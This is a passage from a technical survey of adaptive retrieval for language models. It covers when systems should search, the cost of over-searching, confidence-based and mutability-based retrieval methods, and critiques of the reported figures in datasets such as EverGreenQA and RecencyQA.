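Retrieval can also make reasoning worse. *Adaptive Retrieval helps Reasoning in LLMs* (Shakya, Hartl and colleagues, 2026) tested Llama 3.1 8B on mathematics problems, whose answers never go out of date. On a set of school-level problems, the model solved 82.1% without retrieval, 75.8% when the system always retrieved and 83.2% when the model chose whether to retrieve. On harder problems, the figures were 44.2%, 42.4% and 50.6%. The retrieved text probably did not cause the rise to 50.6%, because retrieval corrected 25 answers on the harder problems and made 25 others wrong.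 The prompt that offered the search tool also differed from the other prompts, which may have changed how the model reasoned.

### Over-searching and its price

Over-searching means searching when it cannot improve the answer. It wastes money and can lead a model to answer a question that has no answer. *Over-Searching in Search-Augmented Large Language Models* (Xie, Gopinath and colleagues, 2026), a study from Apple, measured both effects on 1,188 questions, half of them unanswerable. Some of the unanswerable questions ask about the future, such as who won the 2030 World Cup. Others rest on a false premise, such as how many eggs tigers lay, or leave out essential information, such as a question about the capital of Georgia that doesn't specify the country or the state. The correct response to these is to abstain, which includes expressing uncertainty or asking for clarification.

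The researchers tested nine models with and without a tool that searched Wikipedia up to ten times per question. The table gives the averages.

| Measure | Without search | With search | Change | Relative change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answers to answerable questions | 55.5% | 68.8% | +13.3 points | +24.0% |
| Correct abstention on unanswerable questions | 54.7% | 47.7% | −7.0 points | −12.8% |
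| Tokens per correctness | 382 | 765 | +383 | +100% |

The paper gives the two accuracy changes as "24.0%" and "12.8%", which are relative changes and not percentage points.

Much of the loss in abstention comes from one small model, Hermes3-3B, which abstained correctly on 60.8% of unanswerable questions without search and 27.5% with it. The other eight models fell by only 2.5 points on average. The average fall for all nine may also be somewhat smaller than the paper reports, since its figures for the individual models without search average 53.6%, not 54.7%.

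Based on the reported averages, search raises the total number of correct responses as long as fewer than about two thirds of the questions are unanswerable. If answering an unanswerable question does five times as much harm as missing an answerable one, that threshold falls to about 28%.

Tokens per correctness, or TPC, measures the average cost of a correct response. For each question, let g be the number of tokens the model writes, x the number it reads and n the number of searches. Then

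TPC = sum of (g + 0.25x + 500n) over all questions / number of correct responses.

Correct abstentions count as correct responses. The factor 0.25 reflects that reading a token costs less than writing one, and 500 is the price of a search, measured in written tokens.

That last figure appears to be a mistake. Xie and colleagues base it on prices of $0.60 per million written tokens and $5 per 1,000 searches. At those prices, one search costs as much as 8,300 written tokens. The six models for which they report search counts averaged 0.62 searches per correct response. Correcting the price would raise these models' average TPC with search from about 730 to at least 5,600. At the Google prices above, with written tokens at $3.75 per million, a search costs as much as about 3,700 written tokens.

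TPC can rise even when a search is worth its cost, because it averages over all correct responses, including those the model would have given without searching. Whether to retrieve depends on the cost of each additional correct response. For GPT-4o mini, TPC rose from 176 to 828 with search, and its share of correct responses across both kinds of question rose from 55.5% to 59.7%. With the corrected search price and about 0.8 searches per question, each additional correct response cost roughly ten cents, which many operators would consider worth paying.

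Repeated searches are harder to justify than a single search. Xie and colleagues varied the maximum number of searches OpenAI's o4-mini could make. Its share of correct responses was 57.4% with no searches, 59.9% with one and 60.9% with up to three. With up to 19, the share fell to 60.1% and TPC was nearly double its level at a limit of three.

The study shows little about outdated answers. Replacing the 2025 copy of Wikipedia with one from 2018 lowered average accuracy on answerable questions only from 71.4% to 71.1%, so only a few of its questions can depend on recent facts. The loss in abstention is fairly easy to reverse. Telling six of the models that abstaining was a valid response raised correct abstention from 50.2% to 60.2%, while accuracy on answerable questions fell from 71.4% to 69.9%.

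### Scoring the decision with four cells

A system's final accuracy doesn't show whether it searched at the right times. To test that, an evaluator can sort questions by whether they needed a search and whether the system searched. Pathirage and Srijomkwan (2026), in *Confident Fools or Careful Searchers?*, did this with 400 multiple-choice questions. Half came from news articles of 17 and 18 November 2025, after the models' training cutoffs as far as the researchers knew, and half asked for common knowledge. GPT-5 mini's results were:

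| | Searched | Did not search |
|---|---|---|
| Needed a search | 183 | 17 |
| Did not need a search | 2 | 198 |

GPT-5 mini searched for 91.5% of the questions that needed it and for 1% of those that did not. Mistral Small searched for only 39 of the 191 valid questions that needed it and for none of those that did not. It answered 38 of those 39 correctly, and it abstained on 90 of the 152 questions for which it wrongly skipped the search.

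One kind of error can be much worse than the other. GPT-5 mini still correctly answered 11 of the 17 questions for which it missed a needed search, partly because multiple choice allows educated guesses. If it had searched and been right as often as on the other 183, it would have answered about 14 correctly, so the missed searches lost it about three correct answers. Searching for every question would have added 215 searches. If those searches didn't spoil any answers the model already knew, searching every time would have been the better policy whenever c was below 0.015.

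Deciding whether to search is easier in this test than it often is in practice. The known questions were so familiar that GPT-5 mini answered 99% of them correctly without search, and the others concerned events that no model could have read about. Neither half includes many questions like the one about the finance minister, where the model learned an answer that may since have changed.

The wording of some questions also contained hints. A year or a word such as "recent" appeared in 58% of the news questions, but in only one of the 200 common-knowledge questions. GPT-5 mini ran a search on 98% of the news questions with such a hint and 82% of those without one, while Mistral Small did so on 34% and 2%. The comparison between the models is also imperfect because only Mistral Small was told to save searches for current information and obscure facts.

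An evaluator can test harder questions by running the model several times on each one, with and without search, on the same day. The accuracy with search minus the accuracy without it estimates r − k(1 − s). If this difference exceeds c, the question needed a search for that model on that day. A wrong closed-book answer alone doesn't show that a search was needed, because the answer with search may also be wrong.

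### The case for always searching

When c is low and r is high, a system gains little by skipping searches. If r is 0.92 and c is 0.02, skipping is better only when the model's memory is right more than 90% of the time. Raising r to 0.98 raises that threshold to 96%. The most a system can save by skipping a search is c plus any harm the search would have done, whereas a wrong skip can lose a correct answer. Unless the system estimates k and s well, it may do better to run a search for every factual question.

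The results in *Calibrate-Then-Act* show how much the decision to search depends on the penalty for searching. Ding and colleagues gave Qwen3-8B 1,000 questions about mostly obscure subjects, and each search reduced the value of a correct answer by between 35% and 90%. Their own method gave the model this penalty and estimates of its accuracy with and without retrieval, then let it decide whether to search. The last column below recalculates the scores with a fixed penalty of 0.02 per search.

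| Policy | Questions searched | Accuracy | Score at the study's prices | Score with c = 0.02 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never search | 0% | 22.6% | 0.226 | 0.226 |
| Model decides | 65.3% | 51.2% | 0.293 | 0.499 |
| Always search | 100% | 57.8% | 0.213 | 0.558 |

Always searching scored lowest with the study's search penalties but scores highest with the lower penalty. This comparison puts letting the model decide at a slight disadvantage, because the model would presumably have searched more often if the penalty had been low. On these questions, always searching outscores never searching as long as the penalty per search is less than 0.35 correct answers.

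Extra searches can also be better value than a larger model. *Quantifying the Accuracy and Cost Impact of Design Decisions* (2026) found that Llama 3.1 8B, the smallest model it tested, did better with three searches than most of the larger models did with one. Under a fixed budget, another well-aimed search or better ranking of the results brought the clearest gains.

A search also gives users sources they can check, a benefit not included in the rule. It can help with questions whose answers are stable too, as it did with FreshQA's never-changing questions.

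At Anthropic's price, a service that ran one search for each of a million questions a day would pay $10,000 a day before token charges. Many requests, such as rewriting a paragraph, need no outside facts. Always searching makes most sense for factual questions when the model is strong, the search service is good and a wrong answer would have serious consequences.

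## Deciding by the model's own confidence

The search rule depends on the chance that the model's memory is still right, k(1 − s). Most adaptive retrieval methods estimate only k, the chance that the model learned the fact correctly. They infer it from how well known the subject is, from the probabilities the model assigns to its own words, or from a classifier trained on earlier successes and failures. Estimating k can avoid unnecessary searches for stable facts, but it can't detect when a well-learned fact has changed.

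### Searching for obscure subjects

The simplest method uses only the question. *When Not to Trust Language Models* (Mallen, Asai and colleagues, 2022) assumes that models memorize facts best about subjects that people often write about. It measures a subject's popularity by the monthly views of its Wikipedia page. Its test set, PopQA, has about 14,000 questions generated from Wikidata, such as who directed a film or where someone was born. For each type of question, the paper uses the popularity threshold that gave the highest accuracy on a development set. The system searches if the subject is less popular than the threshold and answers closed-book otherwise.

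On PopQA, searching for every question corrected 17% of GPT-3's answers and turned 10% from right to wrong. GPT-3 scored 34% without retrieval and 41% with it, and a perfect choice between the two would have scored 51%. The best system with popularity thresholds scored 46.5%, 5.3 points more than the best method that treated all questions alike. That score isn't directly comparable with the 51%, because the system also used background texts generated by GPT-3. Models with fewer than 10 billion parameters gained much less from the thresholds, because they stored so little knowledge that the system searched for nearly every question.

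### Searching when a word is improbable

Popularity says nothing about what a particular model has learned. Jiang, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *Active Retrieval Augmented Generation*, used the model's own probabilities instead. Their method, FLARE, writes an answer one sentence at a time:

1. The model drafts the next sentence without new documents.
2. If every token in the draft has a probability of at least θ, the system keeps the sentence.
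3. Otherwise, it removes the least probable tokens and searches with the rest, or has a model write a question about the doubtful part and searches with that.
4. The model rewrites the sentence using the retrieved documents.

FLARE assumes that when a model gives its own words a low probability, it usually lacks the relevant knowledge. On 2WikiMultihopQA, a set of questions that require facts from more than one article, GPT-3.5 with FLARE gave exactly the reference answer 51.0% of the time, compared with 39.4% with a single search at the start and 28.2% with no search. But on StrategyQA, a set of yes-or-no questions, accuracy fell once FLARE searched for more than half of the sentences.

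A low probability can also be harmless, for example when the model could equally well continue with "the" or "a". Su, Tang and colleagues (2024), in *DRAGIN*, therefore weighted each token's uncertainty by its importance. Their score for token i is

Sᵢ = Hᵢ × aᵢ × mᵢ, where Hᵢ = −Σ_v pᵢ(v) log pᵢ(v).

Here pᵢ(v) is the probability of each token v at that position. The entropy Hᵢ is zero when the model puts all the probability on one token and grows as the probability spreads over more tokens. The factor aᵢ is the largest attention weight from any later token to this one, and mᵢ is 0 for common words such as "the" and 1 for all others. When a token's score exceeds a threshold, the system cuts the text off at that token and searches with the earlier words that have the highest attention weights from it. The model then continues from there.

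With Llama 2 13B, DRAGIN scored 31.4% on HotpotQA, compared with 22.3% without any search and 18.0% with FLARE. FLARE's success with GPT-3.5 evidently did not carry over to this model. But on IIRC, a reading-comprehension test, DRAGIN scored 18.5%, below the 19.6% from a single search. DRAGIN also needs the model's attention values, which some commercial services don't provide.

### Training a model to decide

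In *Self-RAG*, Asai, Wu and colleagues (2023) trained a model to decide whether to retrieve as it writes. They first asked GPT-4 whether documents from the web would improve the response to each of several thousand requests. A smaller model learned to imitate these judgments and added them, as special tokens, to 150,000 training examples. From these examples, the final model learned to write both the text and the tokens. When it answers, the system searches if the "retrieve" token has more than a set share of the probability among the possible decisions (0.2 in most tests). Other special tokens grade the retrieved passages and the answers based on them, and the system keeps the best answer.

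The 7-billion-parameter version answered 54.9% of 1,399 PopQA questions about rarely viewed subjects correctly, while ChatGPT with retrieval answered 50.8%. Some of this advantage came from grading the passages, because accuracy fell sharply when the system always used the top passage.

*Adaptive-RAG* (Jeong, Baek and colleagues, 2024) left the answering model unchanged and trained a separate classifier, with 770 million parameters, to choose between no search, one search and repeated searching based on the question. To label the training questions, the researchers tried all three and recorded the simplest one that produced the dataset's reference answer. If all three failed, they assigned one search to questions from datasets of simple questions and repeated searching to those from datasets of multi-step ones.

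With GPT-3.5, Adaptive-RAG reached an F1 of 50.9 with about one search per question. Searching repeatedly for every question gave the same score but took 2.8 searches per question. However, GPT-3.5 scored 48.6 without searching, and with perfect labels Adaptive-RAG would have scored 62.8 with only half a search per question, so its classifier achieved little of the possible gain. In a test with a smaller answering model, the classifier recognised only 31% of the questions that needed no search.

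### Simple measures against elaborate methods

A simpler way to find out whether the model already has the answer is to let it answer and measure its uncertainty. *Adaptive Retrieval without Self-Knowledge?* (Moskvoretskii, Lysyuk and colleagues, 2025) compared 27 such measures with eight published methods, using Llama 3.1 8B and 500 questions from each of six datasets. One measure, maximum entropy, is the highest value of Hᵢ in the closed-book answer. A small classifier uses this value to predict whether the answer is right, and the system searches only if the classifier predicts that it is wrong.

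Each cell below gives accuracy, model calls per question and searches per question. An answer counted as right if it contained the reference answer.

| Method | Natural Questions | TriviaQA | HotpotQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never search | 44.6%, 1.0, 0 | 63.6%, 1.0, 0 | 28.6%, 1.0, 0 |
| Always search once | 49.6%, 1.0, 1.0 | 61.0%, 1.0, 1.0 | 41.0%, 1.0, 1.0 |
| Maximum entropy | 50.6%, 1.7, 0.7 | 65.0%, 1.2, 0.2 | 41.4%, 2.0, 1.0 |
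| Adaptive-RAG | 49.6%, 2.0, 1.0 | 62.8%, 1.5, 0.5 | 41.4%, 4.6, 2.3 |
| FLARE | 45.0%, 3.1, 2.1 | 64.8%, 2.1, 1.4 | 37.2%, 5.1, 4.1 |
| DRAGIN | 48.0%, 4.5, 2.2 | 66.6%, 4.1, 2.1 | 43.0%, 5.1, 2.6 |

The simple measure did best on TriviaQA, where it skipped almost four fifths of the searches and still scored four points higher than always searching. On HotpotQA it searched for 99% of questions, so that result hardly tests how well it decides when to search. Methods that search repeatedly, such as DRAGIN, have an advantage on multi-step questions. On 2WikiMultihopQA, DRAGIN scored 45.6% and the best uncertainty measure scored 38.4%.

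Some elaborate methods took a great deal of computation. Rowen, which looks for inconsistencies between a model's answers in English and Chinese or between different models, made 29 to 55 model calls per question on Natural Questions and scored 49.4%. The simple measures can also take more computation than the comparison shows. One of them, lexical similarity, has the model answer several times and checks how alike the answers are, but its reported number of model calls is always one plus the number of searches, so the extra answers can't have been included.

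Moskvoretskii and colleagues also tested how well each signal separated questions the model could answer from those it couldn't. Their score, AUC, is the chance that measured uncertainty is higher for a question the model got wrong than for one it got right. Random guessing scores 0.5. Maximum entropy scored between 0.62 and 0.71 on the three datasets in the table, and DRAGIN between 0.51 and 0.57. SeaKR, which measures uncertainty from the model's hidden states (the vectors it computes while processing text), scored 0.78 on TriviaQA but 0.37 on 2WikiMultihopQA.

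Researchers still use the older methods for comparison. *Bridging the Long-Tail Gap* (2026) includes Self-RAG as a baseline, and *IntrAgent* (2026) includes DRAGIN. Some newer systems let the model request a search while it reasons, and some agents learn when to do so through reinforcement learning. In the mathematics tests by Shakya and colleagues, Llama 3.1 8B used search on 14% of the easiest problems in the harder set and 60% of the most difficult. It solved 63.7% of the problems on which it did not search and, by calculation, about 30% of those on which it did.

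The paper contrasts that 63.7% with the model's lower score on all the problems when it had no search tool. The comparison overstates the benefit of not searching, because the model mostly skipped the search on easier problems. Still, the choice to skip was a useful sign that the answer was right, and it could be one because the answers to mathematics problems don't change.

### Why a confident answer can be outdated

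Confidence reflects how firmly the model learned an answer from its training text. Thousands of pages from before the June 2026 cutoff name Silva as finance minister, so the model may give her name a probability of 0.97. Her resignation in July does not change the weights, so the same question produces the same probabilities before and after it. No signal computed only from the weights and the question can detect the resignation.

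Suppose an operator is still using the model in June 2027. A user asks who the finance minister is, and the model gives last year's answer, "Silva", with probability 0.97. For simplicity, assume her name is one token and the remaining 0.03 goes to a single alternative.

| Signal | Value for "Silva" | When the method searches |
|---|---|---|
| Token probability (FLARE) | 0.97 | Below θ, which would have to exceed 0.97 |
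| Entropy weighted by attention (DRAGIN) | At most 0.13 | Above a threshold, which Su and colleagues varied from 0.3 to 1 |
| Agreement among five sampled answers | All five identical in 86% of cases | When the answers differ |
| Popularity of the country | High | Below the threshold for this type of question |

At any ordinary threshold, all four methods would skip the search unless one of the sampled answers differed. Setting θ to 0.98 would make FLARE search, but it would then also search for every stable fact the model recalls with a probability of 0.97. The next table shows three such facts a year after the cutoff, using the formula from the previous section and assuming that a search gives the right answer 92% of the time.

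| Fact | Model's confidence | Mean time between changes | Chance that the answer is still right | Gain from searching |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capital city | 0.97 | 300 years | 0.97 | −0.05 |
| Finance minister | 0.97 | 4 years | 0.76 | 0.16 |
| Club's head coach | 0.97 | 2 years | 0.59 | 0.33 |

A system that uses only the model's confidence calculates the same gain from searching, −0.05, for all three questions. Adjusting the confidence to match the model's current accuracy wouldn't separate them either. If the three kinds of question were equally common, answers with a confidence of 0.97 would be right 77% of the time, so the system would search for all three, including the capital, where searching does slightly more harm than good.

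Popularity has the same flaw, and it can even lead the system to skip retrieval just when an answer has changed. When a minister resigns, the news draws readers to the Wikipedia page of a little-known ministry. If the system uses current page views, those visits may raise the ministry above the threshold for skipping retrieval. Mallen and colleagues acknowledge that their measure of popularity depends on time, though most of the facts in PopQA, such as birthplaces and film directors, do not change.

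Adaptive-RAG can keep skipping retrieval after the model's answer has become outdated. Its classifier learns that a type of question needs no search if the model's closed-book answer once matched the reference. The classifier receives only the question, so it will make the same classification years later. Self-RAG is a partial exception because it learned from GPT-4's judgments of whether web documents would help with a request, rather than from the model's confidence. It could therefore learn to search for current officeholders even when it is confident, but it is unclear whether it does, because none of its six test tasks focuses on facts that have changed.

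An outdated name can also make the search worse if the model is confident in it. Suppose FLARE drafts "Silva has been finance minister since 2022" and only the year has a low probability. This triggers a search, and FLARE removes the year from the query but keeps "Silva", which favours pages about her. One of them may report her resignation, but a report about her successor that doesn't mention her would rank lower.

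### How old reference answers hide the problem

The standard tests rarely penalise a method for missing a change in the correct answer, because their reference answers stay fixed. Pletenev, Marina and colleagues (2025), in *Will It Still Be True Tomorrow?*, trained a classifier to separate evergreen questions, whose answers should stay the same, from mutable ones. It labelled 18% of a sample from Natural Questions as mutable, compared with 10% from HotpotQA and 6% from TriviaQA.

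| Dataset | Question | Reference answer | Answer in 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | India's current environment minister | Harsh Vardhan | Bhupender Yadav |
| Natural Questions | City hosting the next Winter Olympics | Beijing | Milan |
| TriviaQA | Current Attorney General for England and Wales | Dominic Grieve | Richard Hermer |
| HotpotQA | Population of the city that contains Yau Ma Tei North | 7.2 million | 7.4 million |

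Milan hosted the Winter Olympics in February 2026, so that updated answer is already outdated too.

In the comparison by Moskvoretskii and colleagues, the system searched a December 2018 copy of Wikipedia prepared by Karpukhin and colleagues, so both the documents and the reference answers were years old. If the model confidently named Harsh Vardhan, its answer was marked right and skipping the search counted as a good decision. If it named his successor, its answer was marked wrong and the test rewarded a search that could only return the old name. These tests can show whether a method detects missing knowledge of the world as it was, but they treat s as zero.

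Pletenev and colleagues found that Llama 3.1 8B, answering closed-book, matched the reference answer for 39.9% of the evergreen questions in Natural Questions and 34.4% of the mutable ones. In SituatedQA, where Zhang and Choi had recorded the new answers, closed-book BART scored 23 points lower on updated questions than on stable ones. The comparison is loose, since the models differ and not every mutable answer had changed, but the much wider gap in SituatedQA suggests that scoring against old reference answers hides much of the drop in accuracy.

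Outdated reference answers could also affect which method appears best. On Natural Questions, the maximum-entropy method beat always searching by one point, or five questions out of 500. If 18% of the questions are mutable, about 90 of the 500 may have reference answers that are out of date or soon will be.

### What uncertainty and today's date could add

A model's uncertainty can partly reflect how often a fact changes. If a club has had five head coaches in six years, the training text contains five competing names, and the model may divide its probability among them. Its low confidence would then trigger a search because the answer changes often. But this signal comes only from changes before the training cutoff, so it is weakest for someone like Silva, who held her post for years before the cutoff and left after it. In tests on 11 models, Pletenev and colleagues found only a weak link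 between uncertainty and whether a question's answer can change over time.

Telling the model today's date lets its probabilities change from day to day, because the input changes. Hossain and colleagues found that a date in the question can bring out a newer name that the weights already contain. A system could therefore ask the model the question with and without the date and search if the answers differ, which requires one more model call.

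That check would miss Silva's resignation, because the weights contain no successor and both answers would name her. To catch changes after the cutoff, the date would have to make the model less confident about who the finance minister is, but not about what the capital is. The model would need to know roughly when its cutoff is, and some models are wrong about theirs by years. It would also need to account for how often ministers change.

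As published, none of the methods in this section uses today's date to decide whether to retrieve, so their results don't show whether doing so would work. The system doesn't have to rely on the model to judge how old its knowledge is, because an operator knows the cutoff and the date and can calculate the age exactly. The system would still need an estimate of how soon the answer to a given question is likely to change.

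## Deciding by how soon the answer will change

A model's confidence is a poor guide to s, the chance that an answer has changed since the training cutoff. Other methods estimate s from the wording of the question, or from what people are currently searching for and publishing. Web search engines needed such methods long before chatbots did, because they had to identify which users wanted fresh results.

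### Bursts in searches and news

Dong, Zhang and colleagues (2010), in *Time is of the Essence*, call a query recency-sensitive if the user expects documents that are fresh as well as relevant, such as a query about an earthquake that has just happened. Yahoo's classifier for such queries, introduced in *Towards Recency Ranking in Web Search* (2010), models the queries that people were sending and the content that websites were publishing at two points in time. If a query has become more probable under these models, the search engine treats it as recency-sensitive.

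When the finance minister, Silva, resigns on 20 July, searches and articles about the ministry jump, so this classifier would classify questions about the minister as needing fresh results. By mid-September, both have returned to normal and a comparison of this week with last week shows nothing unusual, but a model with a June cutoff still answers "Silva". A chatbot would therefore need to look for bursts at any time since its cutoff. It would still miss changes that few people notice, such as a new mayor in a small town, and it would react to many events that change no answer, such as a speech by the minister.

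Questions that need fresh documents are also harder to answer by searching. Dong and colleagues point out that the index more often lacks a relevant page, and that new pages have few of the links and clicks that search engines use to judge quality. These questions therefore have a lower r in the search rule, but a search is still worthwhile if the model's memory is even less reliable.

### Giving the model today's date

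A developer without access to other people's queries can ask the model whether a question needs a search. In *RetrievalQA*, Zhang, Fang and Chen (2024) tested this on 1,271 questions that GPT-4 had failed to answer without retrieval and 1,514 that even the much smaller GPT-2 could answer. They counted only the questions GPT-4 had failed as needing a search.

The TA-ARE method adds today's date and four examples to a plain yes-or-no prompt. Two examples are obscure questions similar to the user's, labelled as needing a search. The other two are easy questions, such as "What is the capital of France?", labelled as not needing one.

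With TA-ARE, five models requested an average of 14.9 percentage points more of the necessary searches. The table compares the share of necessary searches requested with the share of unnecessary ones, which is calculated from the accuracies Zhang and colleagues report for all 2,785 questions. The figures are percentages, and those for GPT-4 come from a sample of 500 questions.

| Model | Searched when necessary, plain prompt | Searched when necessary, TA-ARE | Searched when unnecessary, plain prompt | Searched when unnecessary, TA-ARE |
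|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 67.6 | 83.2 | 16 | 30 |
| GPT-3.5 | 49.3 | 86.3 | 29 | 49 |
| Llama 2 7B | 80.3 | 86.0 | 86 | 91 |
| Phi-2 | 94.1 | 95.5 | 91 | 81 |
| TinyLlama | 39.1 | 54.1 | 42 | 63 |

GPT-4 searched about 15 points more often both when it needed to and when it didn't, so the new prompt mostly made it more likely to search in general. Across all 2,785 questions, the average F1 of the five models' decisions rose by only 2.8 points.

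The date alone did not help reliably. Without the four examples, it raised the average share of necessary searches by 5.9 points, but GPT-3.5's share fell from 49.3% to 36.7%. The date also had little opportunity to help on this benchmark, because only 242 of the 1,271 questions that need a search concern recent news or fast-changing facts. Most of the others are about obscure subjects.

### A classifier trained on two different datasets

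Cheng, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Unified Active Retrieval for Retrieval Augmented Generation*, trained a classifier to detect questions with changing answers and combined it with three others. Their system, UAR, leaves Llama 2 unchanged. The classifiers all read the vector that the model computes for the last token of the user's message, so they add almost no computation. UAR applies them in a fixed order:

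1. If the user asks for a search, the system searches.
2. If the request needs no facts, as with writing a poem, the system does not search.
3. If the answer changes over time, the system searches.
4. For all remaining questions, the system searches only if the model does not seem to know the answer.

This order avoids the main weakness of confidence-based methods. A question about the finance minister should trigger a search at step 3, before UAR checks how well the model seems to know the answer.

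On the researchers' own benchmark, the classifier for changing answers was 99.4% accurate by itself, and the full sequence of steps was 86.7% accurate. But the classifier's examples of changing answers all came from TAQA, the dataset behind *Set the Clock*, and its examples of stable answers all came from TriviaQA. It could therefore tell them apart by style, without learning which answers change.

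Later tests suggest that this happened. Pletenev and colleagues tested UAR on questions that people had asked an AI assistant. They measured weighted F1, which balances misses against false alarms for each of the two types of question, then averages the two scores in proportion to the number of questions of each type. UAR scored 0.50 in English, below the 0.637 of random guessing. The paper reports an average of 0.49 over seven languages, although the seven individual scores average 0.61, and both figures are worse than chance.

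UAR also skipped too many searches on FreshQA. With the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2, it searched for 78.5% of the questions and answered 59.7% correctly, compared with 65.4% when the system always searched. The two policies differ only on the questions UAR skipped, so searching would have raised accuracy on those by about 26 points. Some of them may have stable answers that Llama 2 wrongly appeared able to give without searching. On WebQuestions, whose answers Cheng and colleagues treat as stable, UAR scored 60.5%, compared with 54.0% for always searching and 59.8% for never searching.

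### Evergreen and mutable questions

Pletenev and colleagues built the dataset EverGreenQA from real questions put to the assistant. Trained linguists labelled each question as evergreen or mutable and wrote its answer. In most cases, they treated a fact as established if it had stayed the same for 20 to 30 years. Most of the real questions were mutable, so the researchers added 1,449 synthetic questions to balance the training data. The dataset has 4,757 questions, including 1,270 for testing. GPT-4.1 translated the questions from Russian into six other languages.

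The researchers then trained a small text encoder, EG-E5, on these labels and compared it with language models given ten labelled examples in their prompts. The table shows some of the scores, averaged over the seven languages.

| Method | Weighted F1 |
|---|---|
| EG-E5 | 0.906 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.875 |
| Qwen 2.5 32B | 0.874 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.807 |
| Random guessing | 0.637 |

A small classifier can therefore do this task well, and an operator could run it on every question at little cost. It was somewhat less accurate on questions from another source, scoring 0.872 on FreshQA in English. That score may be slightly too high, because the researchers used FreshQA to decide when to stop training.

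The models' uncertainty was a much weaker signal. Its correlation with mutability ranged from 0.17 to 0.35, where 1 would be a perfect match. Pletenev and colleagues also found that GPT-4o's decisions to search were more closely related to mutability than to uncertainty.

Many of EG-E5's errors involved superlatives. It labelled "What is the most popular social network in the world?" as evergreen and "What is the oldest currency?" as mutable. It also labelled some questions about living people as evergreen, such as how many works Stephen King has written. Classifying such questions correctly requires knowing whether the person is still alive. Questions about events in 2023 and 2024 caused errors too, because the classifier has no access to the current date and so can't determine whether a year is over.

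EG-E5 mistook evergreen questions for mutable ones about twice as often as the reverse. That error does less harm when searches are cheap. An unnecessary search for the oldest currency wastes about two cents at the prices given earlier, while skipping the search for Stephen King's works can produce a wrong answer.

The evergreen label helps with only part of the retrieval decision, because a model may never have learned an evergreen fact and may still be right about a mutable one. On six standard datasets, EG-E5's evergreen score alone was no better than chance at predicting whether Llama 3.1 8B would answer correctly, with an AUC of 0.47 to 0.52. Adding the score to maximum entropy, the uncertainty measure described earlier, raised the AUC from 0.58 to 0.68 on SQuAD, a reading-comprehension dataset, but lowered it from 0.61 to 0.56 on Natural Questions. These datasets can't show the label's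 main benefit because their reference answers are old.

### Predicting how long a fact will last

A finance minister and an exchange rate would both be labeled mutable, although the exchange rate changes much sooner. In *Mitigating Temporal Misalignment by Discarding Outdated Facts* (2023), Zhang and Choi instead predicted how long a fact would last. Their system uses the prediction to lower a model's confidence in answers that are probably out of date. The adjusted confidence reflects both how well the model learned the fact and how likely the fact is to have changed since, which are the two estimates the search rule needs.

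The method made confidence a better guide to accuracy, but the test used only 322 questions from SituatedQA and a single three-year gap, from 2018 to 2021.

The paper also describes two ways the predictions fail. A fact that normally lasts ten years may change after one, and the system may then remain confident in the old answer. Silva's resignation, three weeks after the model's cutoff, is an example. The user asks 11 weeks after the cutoff, and a prediction from the question alone can at best estimate that about 5% of such posts change hands in that time.

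Predictions also fail if the usual duration changes. Suppose a country's finance ministers used to stay for four years, but an unstable coalition government now replaces them every six months. A system that learned the old pattern would search too rarely.

### RecencyQA's twelve classes

*How often do Answers Change?* (Piryani, Mert and Jatowt, 2026) covers both how quickly answers change and how that depends on circumstances. Its dataset, RecencyQA, sorts questions into twelve classes by the expected time until the answer changes: an hour, a few hours, a day, a few days, a week, a few weeks, a month, a few months, a year, a few years, many years and never.

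Each question is also labeled as stationary or non-stationary. A stationary question belongs to the same class in all circumstances. For example, a question about an exchange rate is stationary because the rate always changes quickly. The question of who leads the Olympic medal table is non-stationary because the answer can change within hours during the Games but stays the same between them. In the constant-rate formula used earlier, T would be fixed for the exchange rate but would depend on the date for the medal table.

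By 2024, TA-ARE was already giving models the date to help them decide whether to retrieve, and UAR was searching whenever it classified an answer as changing. FreshQA had also divided questions into never-changing, slow-changing and fast-changing ones. Piryani and colleagues argue in the RecencyQA paper that existing RAG methods cannot decide when to retrieve based on how recent a question's answer must be, but the only RAG work they cite for this is the original RAG and FiD papers from 2020. RecencyQA's contribution is its finer scale and its test of whether models adjust to circumstances.

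### How RecencyQA got its labels

About half of the questions come from FreshQA, SituatedQA and a third benchmark, PATQA. Llama 3.3 70B generated the rest by describing about 120 real-world events and writing 20 questions about each. After removing duplicates, the researchers had 4,891 questions, which they labelled in four steps:

1. Llama 3.3 70B chose one of the twelve classes for each question, 13 separate times. The most frequent choice became the main label.
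2. GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.5 voted on whether the question was stationary.
3. The researchers compared the vote with Llama's 13 choices. If the choices differed, they labelled the question non-stationary regardless of the vote. If the choices were all the same, they labelled it stationary when the vote agreed and discarded it when the vote did not.
4. Llama wrote a short context for each label, describing circumstances in which that label would apply. The researchers kept a context only if it led Llama to choose the intended label again.

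This left 4,031 questions, of which 1,121 are non-stationary. The vote removed 860 questions but did not determine the labels of the rest. Llama's choices differed on every non-stationary question.

Llama's choices can differ for reasons unrelated to circumstances. Suppose it puts a question about a company's chief executive in "a few years" nine times and "many years" four times, because the boundary between the two is vague. RecencyQA would label that question non-stationary even if chief executives at that company always stay for about ten years. RecencyQA could also discard a question whose rate of change does vary, because Llama's choices were all based on the same circumstances.

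The paper also says, incorrectly, that 13 samples guarantee a strict majority because there are only 12 classes. They guarantee only that at least one class appears twice. A strict majority requires seven of the 13 samples to agree, and a split of six, six and one would leave two classes tied for first.

Six graduate students checked 240 of the questions. Three students judged each question, and they could see the contexts. Their majority judgment matched the dataset's class for 76% of questions and its stationarity label for 78%. Counting adjacent classes as matches raised agreement on the class only to 81%. Most of the disagreements about class were therefore at least two classes apart, so vague boundaries between classes can't be the only cause.

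### How well models predicted the classes

Piryani and colleagues tested six open models with 7 to 72 billion parameters. They gave each model only the question and asked it to choose a class. The table shows the scores, in percent, of the two most accurate models.

| Model and prompt | Exact class | Exact or adjacent class |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B, no examples | 40.3 | 64.6 |
| Gemma 3 27B, with examples | 52.1 | 78.9 |
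| Gemma 3 27B, step-by-step reasoning | 38.8 | 65.6 |
| Qwen 2.5 72B, no examples | 36.8 | 76.1 |
| Qwen 2.5 72B, with examples | 50.5 | 78.1 |
| Qwen 2.5 72B, step-by-step reasoning | 43.4 | 81.1 |

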